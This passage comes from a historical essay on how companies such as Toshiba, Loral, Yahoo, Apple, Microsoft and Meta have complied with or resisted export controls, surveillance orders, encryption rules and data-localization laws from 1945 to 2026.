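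Hughes had already lost satellites on Long March rockets in 1992 and 1995. It concluded that the fairing, the shell that protects the satellite during launch, was too weak, and its engineers gave the Chinese the information they needed to fix it. Hughes could not insure further launches without a fix. A Commerce Department official approved the 1995 disclosures but had no authority to do so.

At least three classified studies reportedly found that the companies' help had damaged American security. By 2003 China had reported 28 consecutive successful launches since the failures, though public evidence does not show how many of them benefited from American advice.

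In January 2002 Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement without admitting or denying the charges. It would pay the State Department $14 million over seven years, without interest, and spend the rest on compliance (*Loral arms technology exports lead to $20 million government fine*, Military & Aerospace Electronics). The Justice Department dropped its criminal investigation of the company (Energy Daily, 2002).

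Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000, settled 123 charges for $32 million in March 2003, according to SpaceNews. That sum included a $4 million credit for what the companies had already spent on export compliance and $8 million for further improvements, Via Satellite (2003) reported, leaving $20 million to pay.

### Gains, penalties and delay

| Company | What it stood to gain | Main penalties | Time until discovery |
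|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine | $27.7 million in sales | $15,700 fine; one-year ban on trade with communist countries; three-year exclusion from the US market | Two to three years after the first shipment |
| Kongsberg | About $2 million for the Toshiba controllers | Closure of its trading subsidiary; criminal charge against a manager | Two to three years for the Toshiba sale; about nine for its earliest serious breach |
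| Loral | Safer launches and cheaper insurance | $20 million settlement | About three months after the crash |
| Hughes | Safer launches and cheaper insurance | $32 million settlement, with Boeing | A Commerce official knew of the 1995 disclosures at the time |

The Japanese court's fine was less than 0.1% of Toshiba Machine's sales, so it could hardly have deterred anyone. The trade ban was a larger penalty. If the company lost $100 million in exports at the same profit margin as its $27.7 million in illegal sales, cheating would have been profitable only if the chance of getting caught was below about 28%. Japan later lifted the ban for China, which reduced the loss, but American sanctions increased it.

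But Toshiba Machine's managers could not have made this calculation in 1981. Earlier violations had mostly caused little political trouble, Congress devised its sanctions only after the sale became public, and the managers could not easily have predicted Kumagai's letter. For Toshiba Corporation, the risk far outweighed the gain, because its subsidiary had endangered $2.3 billion in annual American sales.

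In the satellite cases, the government learned of the conduct quickly but took six to eight years to settle. Loral's $14 million fine averaged $2 million a year, while Defense Department officials estimated that a single failed launch could cost insurers $300 million or more. Loral itself would not have saved that whole sum, but the fine was small compared with the losses that more reliable rockets could prevent.

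### Governments with a stake in the sale

MITI both promoted and restricted Japan's exports, and no other ministry checked its licensing decisions. The Christian Science Monitor described the resulting system as "geared to promoting exports". According to Wrubel, Japanese newspapers reported that a MITI official had written Toshiba Machine a memo on ways around the CoCom rules. MITI had earlier let a Japanese shipbuilder sell the Soviet Union a huge floating dock, although Japan's Defense Agency warned that the Soviet navy might use it.

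Norway's government owned Kongsberg, and its trade minister attended the opening of the company's Moscow sales office in 1986. Yet Wicken finds that the industry ministry had little control over the company. King's College London reports that Kongsberg's links to the state made investigators reluctant to pursue the case further.

Norway nevertheless admitted the violations before Japan did, possibly because Kongsberg was developing missiles for the US Navy and could have lost other military customers if it lost that contract. A home government can therefore have a commercial reason to enforce export controls when the country demanding enforcement is also an important customer.

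In 1996 the Clinton administration, which wanted to expand satellite exports, moved their licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Schwartz, who had lobbied for looser controls, was the largest individual donor to Clinton's re-election campaign that year, according to The Washington Times. In February 1998 Clinton approved the launch of another Loral satellite in China while the Justice Department was still investigating the company. The sequence looks suspicious but does not prove that the donations influenced the decision.

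During the Toshiba affair, an American official told The Christian Science Monitor that export controls worked better when commercial, military and diplomatic agencies had to argue with one another. The Hughes case supports this, since the company got its improper clearance from a single official in the department responsible for promoting trade. In 1998 Congress returned satellite licensing to the State Department, effective March 1999. The change applied to every American satellite maker, including those that had broken no rules.

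## Encryption and surveillance orders, 1945 to 2016

### Project SHAMROCK

Surveillance directives require a company to hand over what its customers write and say. During the Second World War, American censors could read every international telegram, and they gave copies of useful foreign messages to military intelligence. The Army wanted to keep receiving these messages in peacetime, so on August 18, 1945, it sent two representatives to New York to ask the telegraph companies for access to foreign governments' messages.

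The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a Senate report of 1976, describes the Army's negotiations with the companies. An ITT official "very definitely and finally refused". Western Union agreed to cooperate unless the attorney general ruled the copying illegal. The Army's representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT's president agreed the same day, on condition that the attorney general found the programme legal. RCA's president was also willing if the attorney general approved.

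The request had no legal force, and complying with it was probably a crime, since the Communications Act of 1934 barred telegraph companies from disclosing messages. The companies' lawyers all advised against complying. Executives were prepared to ignore that advice if Attorney General Tom Clark promised to protect the companies from the consequences. They also worried that the telegraph workers' union would expose them. The surviving documents do not show that Clark made any promise in 1945, but all three companies had begun copying messages by early October.

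In 1947 the companies demanded assurances from the president that they would not face prosecution. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, gave them on President Truman's behalf but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next year Forrestal tried to get Congress to legalize the programme. A Senate committee approved an amendment to do so in a closed session, but the Defense Department didn't want a debate on the Senate floor, and the bill went no further. Forrestal's successor renewed the assurances in 1949.

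The committee found no evidence that the companies asked again, although the programme, codenamed SHAMROCK, ran for another 26 years. The National Security Agency (NSA) took it over in 1952, and the companies did not ask what the agency was doing with the telegrams. From the 1960s the NSA searched the telegrams for the names of American citizens, including antiwar and civil rights activists. In later years its analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month.

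The companies received no payment and said they had acted out of patriotism. The committee's investigator, L. Britt Snider, believed them. His *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* (1999) describes a retired RCA executive who had considered the Army's request reason enough to help. Patriotism probably does explain why the companies helped, but their repeated requests for immunity show that they wanted the government to carry the legal risk. After 1949 the arrangement continued largely out of habit. In 1968 a Western Union vice president found the NSA's microfilm machine in the company's own transmission room. The NSA courier told the company he didn't know the basis for the arrangement, yet Western Union kept giving the agency messages sent to one foreign country until 1972.

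Snider learned of SHAMROCK from a passing reference in the CIA's internal list of its past abuses. The secretary of defense ended the programme in May 1975. That November the committee named the three companies over President Ford's objections, and lawsuits followed. According to Snider, companies and intelligence agencies kept working together but involved more lawyers and put their agreements in writing.

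### Export limits on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that anyone who intercepts it needs the right key, a string of ones and zeros, to read it. In the early 1990s the US government classed most encryption products as munitions, and companies needed a State Department licence to export them. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to quickly approve exports of mass-market products with keys of no more than 40 bits.

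An eavesdropper can break encryption by trying every key. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The NSA could presumably work much faster, which was the reason for the 40-bit export limit. The American version of Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys, which nobody could break by trying them all.

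Shipping two versions complied with the letter of the rules, and Nvidia later did something similar with weakened AI chips for China. Lotus, a software company owned by IBM, had a more elaborate solution. The 1996 export version of its Notes program used 64-bit keys but sent 24 of the bits with each message in a form only the NSA could unlock. The agency then had to search for only 40 bits, while everyone else had to search for all 64.

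The weak versions affected Americans too. Many used Netscape's export browser because they had to show they were in the United States before they could download the stronger one. Programmers also left support for the old export keys in their software for years. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers and websites into using those keys.

Estimates of the cost to companies varied widely. An industry group warned in the mid-1990s that American firms could lose tens of billions of dollars a year by 2000. A National Research Council panel would say only that the loss was at least a few hundred million dollars.

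In April 1993 the Clinton administration asked manufacturers to put the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed, in secure telephones, to allow strong encryption while keeping the government's access to calls. The chip used 80-bit keys, but two government agencies would each hold half of the information needed to unlock any given chip. They would combine the halves when investigators had legal authority to listen. Manufacturers were free to refuse. AT&T built a Clipper telephone, but it found few buyers apart from the government, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that American officials could unlock.

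Clipper also had a technical flaw. Each chip sent a block of data that identified it to investigators, and the receiving chip verified the block with a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, pointed out that the checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer needed less than an hour on average to find a fake block that passed. A caller could then use the chip's encryption while shutting investigators out. The project had effectively ended by 1996.

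That year the administration moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules and offered another bargain. Companies could export encryption with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a system for recovering keys within two years. Software companies and civil liberties groups kept lobbying against the limits, and some companies looked for lawful ways around them. RSA Data Security, a Californian encryption company, opened an Australian subsidiary to sell strong encryption that Australians had written. By 1999 more than half of the House had co-sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls. That May, a federal appeals panel ruled that the First Amendment protected encryption source code as speech, though the full court later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case.

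The administration agreed in September to loosen its limits on encryption exports. From January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single government review. The industry had a strong argument against the limits. Programmers abroad could write equally good encryption, so the limits cost American companies sales without reliably keeping strong encryption from anyone.

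### Qwest and the telephone companies

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NSA again collected Americans' communications data from companies without court orders. A leaked 2009 draft report by the NSA Inspector General calls the main suppliers Companies A, B and C. Company A began giving the agency records of its customers' calls as early as November 2001, and Company B began in February 2002. Company C provided them for a few months from December 2002.

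Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of the Denver telephone company Qwest, says he refused to take part. In his account, reported in CBS News' *Was Qwest Punished For Not Spying?*, he went to NSA headquarters on February 27, 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks, to discuss a $100 million project. The agency also raised another matter, which censors have blacked out of the court papers, and he repeatedly refused because he thought it was improper and illegal. In July the NSA gave other companies a contract he had expected Qwest to get. His lawyer said the government had asked for customers' telephone records without a warrant.

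Nacchio had a strong motive to tell this story. Prosecutors accused him of selling $52 million in shares while he knew Qwest was in trouble, and a jury convicted him in 2007 on 19 counts of insider trading. He wanted to argue that he had been optimistic about Qwest because he expected secret government contracts. The judge did not let him present the retaliation claim, so no jury tested it.

Nacchio's claim of retaliation is the weakest part of his account. emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007), a commentary on the court filings, describes a document from prosecutors that lists Qwest among more than a dozen vendors to the group that won the July contract, so Qwest got some of the business. Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio's trial, defense and conviction* points out that the contracts were too small to explain his optimism. Qwest's revenue was more than $15 billion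 a year, so even the whole $100 million would have added less than 1%.

The refusal itself is more credible. According to the same commentary, prosecutors did not deny in their filing that the NSA had asked for something Qwest's general counsel considered illegal. What the agency wanted is less clear. emptywheel's *Did Nacchio Lie, or Just Misunderstand?* (2007) cites an official who said the NSA was interested only in foreigners using Qwest's network. There may also have been two requests. Fox News' *Ex-Qwest CEO Balked at NSA's Request for Records* quotes the lawyer as saying that Nacchio refused after September 11, when he learned that the government did not intend to use "any legal process".

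The companies that cooperated also came to want legal protection. After The New York Times revealed part of the programme in December 2005, one supplier told the NSA it would prefer a court order to a presidential authorization. A secret court signed the order in May 2006, and according to the NSA Inspector General the agency kept receiving the records without a break. The company handed over the same data as before, but the order protected it if customers sued. In July 2008 Congress gave telephone companies immunity for their past help, which the telegraph companies had never managed to get in writing.

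### Yahoo's secret challenge

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let the government order communications companies to help it monitor people abroad without a warrant for each target. The government served such directives on Yahoo on November 8, and Yahoo refused the same day. Its lawyer argued in a letter that the directives might violate Americans' Fourth Amendment right against unreasonable searches. The letter is attached to the *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (2014), a Justice Department official's statement that was secret until 2014.

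The letter also gave a more practical reason, the risk of lawsuits. The Act protected companies from being sued over their help, but it was due to expire in February 2008, and a directive, which could last a year, might outlast it. Yahoo's lawyer mentioned the suits against telephone companies and called the risk of liability "unacceptable" without a court order. An order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in secret, would give Yahoo separate immunity.

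At the government's request, that court ordered Yahoo to comply on April 25, 2008. Yahoo still did not comply while it prepared an appeal. Its lawyer complained that he had not been allowed to take notes on the page of the ruling that described Yahoo's obligations. On May 6 he wrote that the company would produce nothing until the court decided whether to suspend the order. The Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014) then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week.

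At that rate, Yahoo would have owed $1.75 million after one week and $5.25 million after two. The NZ Herald calculated that the total would have equalled the company's 2008 revenue of $7.2 billion by the end of the twelfth week. The court refused to suspend the order, and Yahoo (2014) reported that it began complying on May 12. If it had refused until it lost its appeal on August 22, it would have owed more than $40 billion.

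The Justice Department sought the fine only after Yahoo lost in court and still refused to obey, as the department later said. Until then, Yahoo's resistance had cost it little besides legal fees. The resistance delayed the surveillance for six months. On appeal, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review held in *In re Directives* that a company could challenge a directive on behalf of its customers, who would never learn of the surveillance and so could not sue. But the court found the surveillance constitutional, and Yahoo did not take the case to the Supreme Court. According to The Intercept (2014), citing The Washington Post, the government used the ruling to press other internet companies to comply.

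### The Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about PRISM, the programme through which the agency obtained data from Yahoo, Google, Skype and other American internet companies. Documents published later showed that the NSA and its British counterpart had also tapped the cables connecting Google's data centres and those connecting Yahoo's, without the companies' knowledge.

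The news was worst for customers outside the United States. PRISM targeted people abroad, and its legal safeguards mainly protected Americans. Even Yahoo, as the Court of Review noted, had limited its constitutional claims to harm to "United States persons", because American law gave most foreigners no comparable right. A German or Brazilian company that stored data with an American firm now knew that the NSA could get that data and that an American court would probably not object.

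Some foreign customers left. In 2014 the German government said it would end a contract with the American telephone company Verizon. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, had predicted that American cloud companies would lose $22 billion to $35 billion in revenue over three years. A loss on that scale is hard to see in the results of Amazon, the market leader. Its cloud revenue rose from about $3 billion in 2013 to $12 billion in 2016, though it might have grown faster without the disclosures.

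Companies still acted on the fear of losing customers. Google and Yahoo encrypted the links between their data centres. Several companies sued for permission to publish the number of secret orders they received, and in January 2014 the government let them give approximate figures. Jobs & Hire's *U.S. Threatened Hefty Fines To Make Yahoo Hand Over User Data* (2014) reported that worries about business were part of the companies' motive. Yahoo also pressed for the release of records from its own court case, and in September 2014 its general counsel announced on the company's blog that some 1,500 pages would become public. The government's request for the fine had been due to stay secret until 2033. Losing the case had brought Yahoo no commercial benefit in 2008, but the company could now cite it as evidence that it had fought for its users.

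### Apple and the FBI

The same month, Apple released an iPhone operating system that encrypted most of the data on a phone with a key derived partly from the owner's passcode. Apple did not keep the passcode, so it could no longer extract the data for the police. Prosecutors said it had done so in about 70 earlier cases.

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a gunfight with police. The FBI recovered the husband's iPhone, which belonged to his employer, the county. Apple had already given investigators data from his online backups. The phone might erase its contents after ten wrong passcode guesses, and it enforced longer and longer waits between guesses. On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would remove these protections so that the FBI could try every passcode by computer. Apple's chief executive,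 Tim Cook, published a refusal the same day.

The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions, in this case a search warrant. In 1977 the Supreme Court used the act to make the New York Telephone Company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden was and whether the government needed the help. Prosecutors argued that Apple met this test because its phones accepted only software that it had approved. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, a modest burden for such a large company. The county had consented to the search, and Apple could keep the software on its premises and destroy it afterwards.

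Apple replied that the telephone company had been a regulated utility that already used such devices, whereas Apple would have to create something it considered dangerous. In 1994, Congress had required communications companies to help investigators but had chosen not to impose this duty on companies like Apple. Apple also argued that computer code is speech, so the order would force it to say something it did not believe. It said the burden would extend beyond one phone. The Manhattan district attorney had 175 locked iPhones waiting, which gave this argument some support.

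On February 29 a magistrate in Brooklyn rejected a similar request in a drug case, largely because Congress had considered such powers and not granted them. His ruling did not bind the California court. On March 21, the day before the California hearing, the FBI said that an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it had the data and dropped the case. In April prosecutors also abandoned their appeal in Brooklyn, because someone had given them the passcode. American courts generally do not decide disputes that no longer matter to the parties, so the question remained open. Britain raised a version of it in 2025, when it secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups.

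Prosecutors accused Apple of protecting its brand. Apple did have a commercial interest in refusing, since it earned about 65% of its revenue outside the United States and other governments would have been interested in any tool it built for the FBI. But this does not prove that Cook's stated concern for security was insincere, because security and commercial interest were both reasons to refuse. Apple could also resist more easily than Yahoo, because it could argue its case in public and faced no daily fine while the magistrate considered its objections.

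### Do companies really resist?

Alan Rozenshtein's article *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) attributes companies' resistance to government surveillance to financial and ideological motives. The title refers to companies, such as Apple, Google and Facebook, that hold so much of the public's data that the government cannot easily conduct surveillance without them. They resist through lawsuits, product design and political campaigns. Rozenshtein argues that this also strengthens other checks on surveillance, because it brings disputes before Congress, the courts and the government's own economic and diplomatic agencies.

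Apple fits this description almost perfectly, and the encryption lobby of the 1990s fits the political part of it. Yahoo litigated as the theory predicts, but its financial motive differed from Apple's. The case was secret, so Yahoo could not have expected to win customers by fighting. Its letter suggests that it feared lawsuits, and its executives may simply have believed that the directives were unconstitutional.

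The telegraph and telephone companies mostly cooperated, which limits how far the theory extends beyond the internet companies it was written about. They had fewer foreign customers who might leave, and they could expect their help to stay secret. The exception is Qwest, which did not cooperate if Nacchio is telling the truth.

Even the internet companies usually hand over some data. *Developments in the Law* (2018) reports that in one six-month period Google received 16,823 requests from American authorities and Twitter received 2,111, and that each produced at least some information in about 80% of cases. This is consistent with Rozenshtein, who expects companies to comply minimally with valid orders rather than refuse them. A request for ten documents that yields only one still counts towards the 80%, so the figure doesn't measure how hard these companies resist.

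Rozenshtein is less comfortable with resistance through product design. A company that sues leaves the decision to a judge, but one that redesigns its phones can defeat a lawful warrant without any public decision. In the San Bernardino case, Apple's design made the search slower and more expensive but did not prevent it. The FBI paid for outside help, which one senator later said cost $900,000, and reportedly found nothing of real significance on the phone.

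## Data localization and conflicting laws, 2013 to 2026

### Why governments want data stored at home

After the Snowden disclosures in 2013, more governments adopted data localization laws, which require data to be stored or processed inside a given country. Russia passed one in July 2014. China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 imposed the requirement on operators of critical infrastructure.

Governments often present data localization laws as protection from foreign spying, but they also have other reasons to want them. Police who need a suspect's messages from an American company normally have to ask the US government for help under a treaty, which can take many months, but they can search a server in their own country with a local warrant. Local storage also brings business to domestic data centres and gives the government property and employees to threaten if a company later refuses an order.

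Whether a government can read stored data depends more on who holds the encryption keys, and whether it can compel that holder, than on which country the data is in. *Apple in China* (2018) points out that most data in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, sat on servers belonging to companies such as Amazon and Google. Those companies could not read the files because Apple kept the keys. If an American company stores encrypted files in Frankfurt and keeps the keys in California, German police who seize the server cannot read the files, but a US court can order the company to decrypt them. If only the customer has the keys, neither government can get readable data from the company.

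### Apple in China

Until 2018, Apple kept the encryption keys to Chinese iCloud accounts in the United States. American law generally bars companies from giving the contents of customers' messages to a foreign government, so the Chinese authorities had to go through the American legal system to get them. On February 28, 2018, Apple handed its mainland iCloud service to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), its state-owned partner in a $1 billion data centre. Caixin Global's *Apple Hands Off China iCloud Data Operations* (2018) reports that Apple did this to comply with China's rules on cloud computing. According to The Hacker News' *Apple Transfers Chinese Users' iCloud Data to State-Controlled Data Centers* (2018), the change affected about 130 million users, and Apple moved their encryption keys to China along with their data.

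Apple said it had argued unsuccessfully against applying these laws to iCloud. It said that closing the service would have left Chinese customers with less privacy and security (quoted in The Daily Star's *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears*). Apple also said that it would control the keys itself. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, replied that this might not help, because the government could seize the server that held them (Apple World Today's *Apple to begin hosting Chinese users iCloud accounts*).

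The New York Times reported in 2021 that Apple had made GCBD the legal owner of the data, which got around the American ban on disclosure. Apple had given the Chinese authorities no iCloud contents in the years before the move. By mid-2020 it had reported handing over contents in nine cases, but did not say how many accounts were involved.

The maximum fine for storing data abroad in breach of the Cybersecurity Law was 500,000 yuan (about $80,000), a trivial sum for Apple, but the authorities could also suspend a company's business or revoke its licences. Apple could hardly risk either penalty, because its sales in Greater China were $44.8 billion in its 2017 financial year, about a fifth of its worldwide total, and Chinese factories assembled most of its products.

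### LinkedIn and the Navalny app in Russia

Russia made a similar demand of the American professional network LinkedIn, which had much less to lose. In August 2016 a Moscow court found that LinkedIn was storing Russians' data abroad and processing information about people who had never signed its user agreement, according to the law firm Hunton. LinkedIn lost its appeal on November 10. A week later it became the first major social network that Russia blocked, according to Reuters' *Russia Starts Blocking LinkedIn Social Network* (2016). The company asked to meet the regulator, Roskomnadzor, but never moved the data.

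LinkedIn had more than six million members in Russia, about 1.3% of its total. If they had brought in as much revenue on average as members elsewhere, Russia would have accounted for about $38 million of LinkedIn's roughly $3 billion in revenue in 2015, though the true figure was probably lower. The fine for breaking the law was then at most 10,000 roubles, or about $150, so the block was the only significant penalty.

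Other companies were more willing to comply. Roskomnadzor said that Google, Uber, eBay and Booking.com had already taken steps to move Russians' data, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia to block access to LinkedIn following court ruling on user data*. Microsoft, which was buying LinkedIn, had passed a localization inspection that year, according to IAPP's *Why LinkedIn was banned in Russia*. Microsoft therefore knew how to comply, which suggests that LinkedIn's reasons for not complying were not mainly technical.

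Many observers thought Roskomnadzor had singled out LinkedIn to pressure larger companies, according to an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Russia's later conduct supports this view. Facebook and Twitter also kept their data abroad, but a Moscow court only fined them 4 million roubles (about $63,000) each in 2020. Russia did not block them until it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

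In 2021, Russia pressed Apple and Google to remove an app rather than move data. Supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny had built the app to tell voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party in each district. Meduza (2021), a Russian news site, reports that Roskomnadzor ordered the companies to disable it on August 19 and on September 16 threatened them with massive fines. Both removed it from their Russian stores the next day, as voting in the parliamentary election began. Navalny's aide Leonid Volkov accused them of giving in to "the Kremlin's blackmail" (Meyer, 2021, *Apple and Google's removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire*).

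Russia was a small market for Google. Its Russian subsidiary took in about 134 billion roubles in 2021, roughly $1.8 billion, or 0.7% of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Apple does not publish its revenue from Russia. Google could also afford large fines, such as the 7.2 billion roubles (about $98 million) that a Moscow court imposed in December 2021 for repeatedly failing to delete banned content.

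The companies' employees in Russia were harder to protect. Sources told The New York Times that officials had threatened to prosecute named Google employees. RFE/RL, citing AFP, reported that Apple's staff had faced "bullying tactics and threats of arrest". These sources were anonymous, but their account would explain why Google and Apple suddenly obeyed an order they had ignored for four weeks. LinkedIn had no office in Russia, so the authorities had nobody to arrest. In July 2021 Russia had passed a law requiring large foreign internet companies to open local offices, which would make more of them vulnerable to such threats.

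### Microsoft's emails in Ireland and the CLOUD Act

The US government wanted data that American companies stored abroad, regardless of local law. In December 2013 a federal magistrate in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over account information from its American servers but refused to retrieve the emails, which it stored in Dublin. Prosecutors argued that Microsoft's staff could retrieve them without leaving the United States. Microsoft replied that the search would take place in Ireland, so the government should ask Ireland for help under a treaty.

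After a district judge upheld the warrant in 2014, Microsoft agreed to be held in contempt of court so that it could appeal, and it paid no fine during the appeal. Yahoo had been in a much weaker position in 2008, when the government sought a daily fine against it. An appeals court ruled for Microsoft in July 2016, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court had ruled in the Microsoft case. The act requires companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control even if they store it in another country, as the French technology site ActuIA explains. The Court then dismissed the case as moot. Microsoft, Apple, Google and Facebook had all supported the bill. The law undid Microsoft's victory on appeal, but it replaced conflicting court rulings with one rule and gave companies a formal way to object.

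The CLOUD Act lets a company ask a judge to cancel or change an order only if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and obeying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain has such an agreement, but the European Union does not. In other cases, a company has to rely on a judge's general willingness to respect foreign law.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect two months after the CLOUD Act, can conflict with it. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. A company that breaks the GDPR's transfer rules can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. An American company ordered to hand over a European customer's data may therefore have to choose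 between contempt of court at home and a fine in Europe.

### Schrems II and Meta's fine

Europe's highest court ruled on a broader version of this conflict in July 2020. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, had complained that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could get it. In *Schrems II*, the court struck down Privacy Shield, an agreement that thousands of companies used to send personal data across the Atlantic. It found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in court. One of the laws it examined had replaced the Protect America Act, which Yahoo had fought.

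The court still let companies send data under standard contract terms, in which the recipient promises to protect the data to European standards. But a company must stop sending data if the recipient's national law makes that promise impossible to keep. A contract between Facebook's Irish and American companies could not bind the NSA, so Facebook could not fix the problem by rewording it.

Facebook, now called Meta, kept sending the data. In May 2023 Ireland's data protection regulator fined it €1.2 billion (about $1.3 billion), the largest GDPR fine up to then. The regulator gave Meta five months to suspend the transfers. It had not wanted to impose a fine, but a board of European regulators overruled it.

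Meta objected that it used the same legal method as thousands of other companies, and that the real conflict was between governments. This is a fair description of the problem, but Meta also had a strong financial reason to continue the transfers. Its finance chief had said the month before that about 10% of its worldwide advertising revenue came from Facebook users in the EU. That was roughly $11 billion a year, so the fine equaled about six weeks of that revenue. Meta had continued the transfers for almost three years after the court's ruling.

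Meta never had to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, because the EU approved a new agreement in July 2023, before the deadline. The agreement was based on American promises to limit surveillance and let Europeans complain to a special review court. Meta had in effect waited for the two governments to settle their differences, at a cost it could afford.

The new agreement did not change the CLOUD Act. On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to the US government without France's consent. PPC Land reports that he said he could not, even though the data was in European data centres.

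Carniaux added that such a disclosure had never happened. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, he said Microsoft checks every American request and refuses any that are formally unfounded, but must obey valid ones. Outsiders cannot easily verify that no such disclosure has occurred, because Microsoft needs the US authorities' permission to tell a customer about a request. A document from the French National Assembly cites his testimony as a reason to move government data to French cloud providers. Microsoft could therefore lose public contracts because of the US law, even if it has never had to apply that law to French data.

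### Britain's order over iCloud backups

In January 2025 Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, gave Apple a technical capability notice. The legal scholars Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that such a notice requires a company to be able to help when the authorities later obtain a warrant, but does not itself authorize surveillance. It can also require the company to remove encryption it has applied. The company needs the government's permission to reveal that the notice exists.

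The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that keeps the encryption keys to most of a customer's data on the customer's devices. Without it, Apple holds the keys and can unlock backups and photographs. The Washington Post revealed the notice in February, and Apple withdrew the setting from British users the same month. According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*, Apple said it was "gravely disappointed" and would never build a master key to its products. It also challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases.

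Apple only partly complied with Britain's first order when it withdrew the feature there, although The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* concludes that the withdrawal was effectively compliance. A court filing showed that the order covered iCloud users anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, and Apple continued to offer the feature everywhere except Britain. The withdrawal probably cost Apple little, since it does not charge for the feature. Building a way into foreign customers' accounts would have damaged its business in every other country, a risk it had also cited when it refused to help the FBI in 2016.

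Apple's home government then intervened. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review in February, and President Trump compared the demand to something China would do. On August 19, 2025, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in September the Home Office issued a second order, covering only British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) cites a Financial Times report in which senior British officials said the US government was no longer pressing them to withdraw the order. This suggests that the American government had objected mainly to British access to Americans' data.

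The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed another in July 2026. By then Britain was also restricting what Apple could tell the US government. Two members of Congress wrote to the tribunal that Apple had asked to discuss the matter with both the executive branch and Congress. Britain let Apple brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff, but barred it from giving Congress further detail.

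On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, although the government had argued that confirming it would harm national security. The judges reasoned that official confirmation would tell criminals and hostile states little they did not already know from the press. They have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, but will do so in the first half of 2027, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026).

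Two days after the ruling, new British users still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Apple has told existing users that they will have to switch it off but has not set a deadline. Nearly two years after the first order, a warrant served on Apple therefore still does not give access to some British accounts.

### The TikTok law

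The U.S. government gave American companies conflicting instructions about the video app TikTok. Congress feared that China could use TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. An April 2024 law gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. If it did not, app stores could no longer distribute TikTok and hosting companies could no longer support it, with a penalty of $5,000 for each user. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline.

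TikTok had about 170 million American users. Mobile World Live reported that Matt Schettenhelm, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, calculated that Apple or Google could owe $850 billion if it broke the law. This is an upper limit, because the statute counts only users who obtained, kept or updated the app as a result of the violation. But even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the full penalty would have meant an expected cost of $850 million, almost certainly more than either company could earn from TikTok in a few weeks.

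President Biden's officials said they would leave enforcement to Donald Trump, who was about to take office. On January 18 Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores, and the service went offline. The next morning Trump promised on social media to pause the law and protect companies that supported the app. Oracle and Akamai, which provided TikTok's web services, brought the service back after an outage of about 14 hours, according to NHPR's *TikTok is back online in the U.S* (2025). Apple and Google did not restore the app to their stores.

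Oracle and Akamai took a large legal risk, because Trump was not yet president and his social media post could not suspend a statute. Oracle had a commercial reason to take that risk. It had warned investors that losing TikTok as a customer would hurt its revenue. Apple and Google had less commercial reason to do the same, since TikTok was one of millions of apps in their stores.

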